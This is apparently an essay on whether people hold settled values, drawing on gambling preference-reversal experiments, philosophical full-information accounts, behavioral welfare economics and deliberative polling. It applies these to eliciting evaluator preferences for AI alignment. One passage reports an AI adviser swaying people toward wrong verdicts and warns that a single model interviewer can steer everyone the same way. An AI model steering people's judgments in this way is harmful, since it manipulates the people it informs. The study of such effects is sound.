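Some of the best evidence against settled values comes from experiments on gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2. Their expected values were almost equal, at \$3.95 and \$3.94. About an hour later, the students saw each bet separately and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play it.

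If both questions measured the same underlying value, students would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. The table gives the results for six such pairs.

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students who chose the safe bet later priced the long shot higher 83% of the time. Random errors cannot explain this. If each student truly preferred one bet and sometimes answered wrongly, the shares who preferred each bet would have to multiply to about 0.295, but two shares that add up to 1 never multiply to more than 0.25. Indifference doesn't explain it either, because students' preference for the safe bet, on a four-point scale, was as strong when they later priced it below the long shot (3.10) as when they priced it above (3.06).

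Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward too little, whereas people choosing between two bets give more weight to the odds. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews later studies that support this. When the prizes were non-monetary, such as restaurant meals, reversals fell from 41% to 24%, presumably because the prizes and the prices were no longer both in money. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to discredit the original reversal finding but replicated it.

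Developers who ask evaluators for their willingness to pay, as Whitfill and Slocum did, could have the same problem. An evaluator's amounts may conflict with her choices even if she has noticed everything relevant, because the two kinds of question make her weigh the considerations differently. Neither answer is obviously her true value. Slovic warns that calling a bet "overpriced" does not mean that the choice was right and the price wrong.

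He concludes that people often construct preferences while answering. Simon (2008) repeats a comparison from earlier work, that preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked in the title of a 1991 paper whether there was "anything in there" to elicit. The summary of his 2012 chapter, *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, suggests as a partial answer that people have basic values and construct specific preferences from them. An evaluator may always have cared about patients' safety without having a view on how much safety she would give up for a clearer explanation. The considered weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the earlier examples may not exist until someone asks for them.

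Reflection can remove reversals. In a smaller experiment with real money, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 14 men about each pair of bets three times and urged them to reconsider. Eleven still gave at least one reversal. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after learning that an experimenter could repeatedly profit by selling them the long shot at their own price, swapping it for the safe bet they preferred, and buying that back at their lower price. The other two refused to change anything.

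Experience with gambling did not prevent preference reversals. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) studied players staking their own money in a Las Vegas casino and found reversals in 185 of the 229 cases (81%) in which a player had chosen the safer of two favorable bets. According to Slovic, economists eventually eliminated reversals in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

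People can therefore learn to be consistent, but consistency does not determine which answer they should give up. One student could lower his price for the long shot, while another could switch his choice to it. Both would then be consistent, but they would rank the bets in opposite orders.

### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers have looked for a standard that would settle such cases. According to full-information accounts, which Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed in the 1970s and 1980s, what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew everything relevant about her options. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, but would love it. Eating pineapple would benefit him despite his lack of interest. In Railton's version, a person's good depends on what her informed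 self would want her actual, uninformed self to want. For example, her informed self has no use for a reference work but would want her uninformed self to consult one.

Xing's deliberative value closely resembles these accounts, so objections to them matter here. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. As reconstructed in *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the writer Gwern, the argument is that the informed person may have to experience two lives to judge them fairly. If she lives them one after the other, her memories of the first change what the second is like, since village life feels different to someone who remembers being famous. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may prefer whichever one she is living, and the account then needs a way to choose between her judgments.

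Gwern replies that the argument requires a judge who never errs, and that this requirement would rule out almost any moral theory. A commenter on the post suggests accepting that if equally well-informed versions of a person disagree about which of two lives is better, neither is better for her.

Norlin (1995) reviews related objections by the philosopher Connie Rosati. A blunt person might need empathy she lacks to fully understand how her remarks hurt her friends. Her informed self would then care about something she doesn't, and it is unclear why its wishes should matter to her. Rosati also doubts that anyone could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of insensitivity and still have a personality of her own from which to choose between them. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine, not impossible. He adds that the objections lose their force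 if "full information" means only what the person herself is capable of knowing.

The warfarin case is straightforward under that more modest standard. An evaluator can learn about the bleeding risk in a minute and remain the same person. The woman with the elderly father would need to know what years of caring for him would be like, and those years might change her. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the difficulty as finding a stable standard of well-being when preferences are unstable. If she would come to prefer the care home after keeping her father at home, and the reverse after moving him out, her later preferences would count against either choice.

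The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should want to correct those desires. We repair a watch because the time does not depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, it could never be wrong, and we would have no reason to repair it. Sobel replies in his 2009 article that information lets a person respond to what an option is really like. For example, people who want to find their favorite ice cream clean their palates between samples and vary the order, even though only their own liking makes a flavor their favorite.

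Sobel's reply justifies giving evaluators a reference work and changing the order in which they hear arguments. It gives less support to having an interviewer suggest what a wiser person would care about, because such suggestions add something beyond an accurate picture of the options.

### The rational agent inside

Economists have had a similar dispute about people who choose inconsistently. Many behavioral economists treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to infer what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Xing's equation can be read the same way, with deliberative value belonging to the inner agent while the attention multiplier and the default make up the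 shell.

Suppose an evaluator choosing between a funny birthday message and a tender one picks the funny one after a cheerful morning and the tender one after a call from an old friend. She made no error of fact or logic either time, so asking what she would have chosen had she reasoned correctly doesn't single out either message. A developer who fits Xing's equation to her choices will still assume a value gap and attribute the variation to something else.

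Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, identifies and questions three claims in this critique: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying such preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *‘On the Econ within’*, where they clarify their description of the approach and acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse it.

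Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already proposed a form of behavioral welfare economics that does not assume an inner agent. They rank option $A$ above option $B$ for a person only if she never chooses $B$ when $A$ is available, leaving aside choices made under excluded conditions. An economist may exclude a condition if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood her options under it.

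For the warfarin pair, a developer could exclude choices that evaluators made without knowing about the interaction. If an evaluator's remaining choices all favor the plain answer, it ranks higher for her. For the birthday messages, her choices in both moods count and they conflict, so neither message ranks higher. This method avoids inventing a preference, but it often leaves options unranked, and someone must still decide which conditions to exclude.

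### Two fair conversations with different results

A measurement of the care-home decision can go wrong even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose an interviewer has one good argument for the care home, based on the woman's own health, and one for keeping her father at home, based on what she owes him. Either argument would shift her log odds by 1 if she had no view yet. Once she leans one way, an argument against her view moves her only half as far, because she interprets it in light of what she has already accepted.

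If she hears the health argument first, her log odds of choosing the care home rise to 1, and the duty argument then lowers them to 0.5. If she hears the duty argument first, her log odds end at −0.5. Going over both arguments again widens the difference.

| Times she has heard both arguments | Chooses the care home, health first | Chooses the care home, duty first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
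| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 82% | 18% |

Philosophers call this path dependence. Both conversations contain the same true and relevant considerations, and each leaves her with a view that she would defend and hold more firmly as she thinks about it. There is no more reason to think that one conversation uncovered what she valued all along than that the other did.

If half of a group of such people hear one order and half hear the other, they will split evenly. This split comes from path dependence, but a developer might mistake it for a near-tie or a hidden difference. Further deliberation helps to distinguish the cases. When people learn a decisive fact about a hidden difference, their judgments move in the same direction whatever they believed before. Under path dependence, further deliberation can make their judgments diverge.

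### What there is to identify

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of procedures that a developer accepts as fair, such as those that present the same arguments in different orders, and let $\Delta_p$ be the value gap that a person settles on after procedure $p$. For practical purposes, a single deliberative value exists if $\Delta_p$ is the same for every $p$ in $\mathcal{P}$. If $\Delta_p$ varies, the developer can still aim to identify something else.

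One option is to use the whole set, $\{\Delta_p : p \in \mathcal{P}\}$. If fair procedures put the plain warfarin answer ahead by 3 to 5 points, the developer knows which answer is better and roughly by how much. In the care-home example, if the final log odds equal the gap, the set after three rounds contains −1.5 and 1.5, so it does not determine which answer is better. The developer could then use Lazzati and Metelli's rule and choose the answer with the smallest worst-case loss. An answer that explains both considerations and leaves the decision to the user might do better by this rule than one that argues for either side.

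A distribution also shows how often each result occurs. This requires a weight for each procedure, which the person's values do not determine. If interviewers raise her health first 90% of the time, she will favor the care home at the end of most conversations, although nothing about her has changed. The average can also mislead, because a mean gap of 0 describes neither of the views she might end up with.

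The developer could instead choose one procedure and define the target as its result. For example, the target could be what a person concludes after spending half an hour with a reference work and hearing the main arguments in random order. Identification is then simple in principle, because the developer can run the procedure on a sample of people and estimate the result. It is harder to defend the choice of procedure, including its length and who selects the arguments. The reflective dialogues of Blair and colleagues already work this way, since each model learns what a person values after one particular conversation.

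### What deliberation does to opinions

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polls, which apply a stated procedure to ordinary citizens. Organizers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for moderated discussions and questions to experts. Participants then answer the same survey again. A control group answers both surveys without attending, so organizers can subtract the effects of news and of answering twice. If support for a policy rises from 45% to 60% among participants and from 45% to 50% in the control group, the event accounts for 10 of the 15 points.

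In America in One Room, a 2019 event of this kind, more than 500 American voters discussed five issues over a long weekend. Compared with a control group, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on divisive policies. Deliberation can therefore change opinions without polarizing people as it does in the care-home example. But comparing participants with people who stayed at home shows only that the event as a whole had an effect. It doesn't separate the effect of what participants learned from the influence of the moderators, the briefing or the wish to get along. To separate these, organizers would need a second event with different moderators or a different briefing.

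Surveying people again months later shows whether a change in their views lasted, but not whether deliberation revealed the new view or created it. A view that an interviewer created may last as long as one she uncovered. A change that fades may have come from social pressure, or the participants may have forgotten the facts that justified it.

Conversational AI makes the question more pressing. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a single AI adviser swayed people toward both right and wrong verdicts, and the researchers could check which were right. Answers to questions of value can't be checked this way, so it may be hard to distinguish a person who was led to a conclusion from one who reasoned her way to it.

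A thousand human interviewers have different leanings, which partly cancel out. When one model conducts every interview, as in Anthropic's study, any leaning it has affects everyone in the same direction, and a larger sample will not reduce that effect.

### Telling learning from steering

A person learns when her judgment changes because of a fact or reason that she can examine for herself. An interviewer steers her when the change depends on what the interviewer wants or how they arrange the conversation. Most conversations involve both. A developer can look for steering by randomly assigning people to versions of a conversation that differ in one respect and comparing their judgments afterward.

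| What the developer varies | What a difference would suggest | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the arguments | Path dependence | Considerations missing from both orders |
| Interviewer | Influence from the interviewer | A leaning that all the interviewers share |
| Time until the final judgment | Passing mood or social pressure | Influence that lasts |
| Whether the conversation includes the key fact | Learning from that fact | Whether people weigh the fact as they would on reflection |

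The last comparison is especially useful for the warfarin pair. If evaluators move toward the plain answer only when the interviewer mentions the interaction, they probably learned from that information. If they move just as far when the interviewer leaves it out, something else persuaded them. The interviewers should also differ in more than name, since two chatbots with the same underlying model would probably have the same leanings.

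The developer also needs a group that has no conversation, because people often change their answers when asked the same question again. Asking people whether they endorse their new view adds little on its own because of choice blindness. It may help to tell them how the conversation could have influenced them, show them the strongest argument from the other version of the conversation, and then ask again.

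A judgment that passes all these tests is robust to the changes the developer tried. This would not prove that the judgment existed before the deliberation, but for most purposes that may not matter. If every fair conversation would lead someone to the same view, a developer can act on that view whether the conversations revealed it or created it.

### The case for ordinary choices

The more a developer does to improve people's judgments, the more it influences the result. Someone must decide which facts are relevant, which arguments are fair and which choices are mistakes. A company could make these decisions in good faith and still end up with a model of what its own staff think people should want. Relying on people's ordinary choices leaves less room for this influence and respects a person's authority over her own life, including her right to prefer a cheerful answer to a thorough one.

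The economist Robert Sugden criticizes the widespread idea that behind their inconsistent behavior people have consistent "latent" preferences that economists could use to measure welfare (Thoma, 2020). He wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements that people could agree to (Collins, *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*). Applied to chatbots, this would favor letting users choose among styles and change their minds, without a theory of what they would want on reflection.

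Relying on ordinary choices seems right for tone, length and humor, because users see what they are getting and can easily switch. But designers still influence those choices by deciding which answers to show and how to format them. Ordinary choices also fail when people can't see what they are choosing, as in the ibuprofen example. A developer can tell an evaluator about the drug interaction and let her choose again without assuming that there is a rational agent inside her. The case for ordinary choices therefore gives developers a strong reason not to reshape what people care about, but little reason to leave a plain error of fact uncorrected.

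### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences should be the target of alignment at all. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, that preferences change with context, and that some values have no common scale. They conclude that a reward model suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one consideration against another, but is a poor guide for a general-purpose assistant. They argue that such an assistant should instead follow norms that fit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

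A chatbot that gives medical information might have to check for dangerous drug interactions, state its uncertainty and refer urgent cases to a doctor. These duties would hold even if most users preferred fluent answers that ignored them. The developer also wouldn't need to work out what each user would value after unlimited reflection. In the care-home case, a norm against pressing users toward one side of a personal decision could guide the chatbot even though the woman has no settled preference.

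The proposal also changes what developers ask evaluators. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize current methods for confusing judgments about a particular norm with overall preferences. The question "Does this answer warn about dangerous drug interactions?" has a more definite meaning than "Which answer do you prefer?" A pharmacist can answer the first question without sharing the patient's tastes.

Agreeing on norms has difficulties too. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that nurses may emphasize holistic care while doctors emphasize accurate diagnosis, although both accept principles such as avoiding harm. Pooling their preferences could hide this difference, and a negotiation would have to resolve it or allow different standards for different tools. Li also reports the concern that norms without a stated justification may result from manipulation or unequal power,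 and notes that participation works best for communities that already have the means to organize it. The order of arguments could influence a negotiation, as it does an interview.
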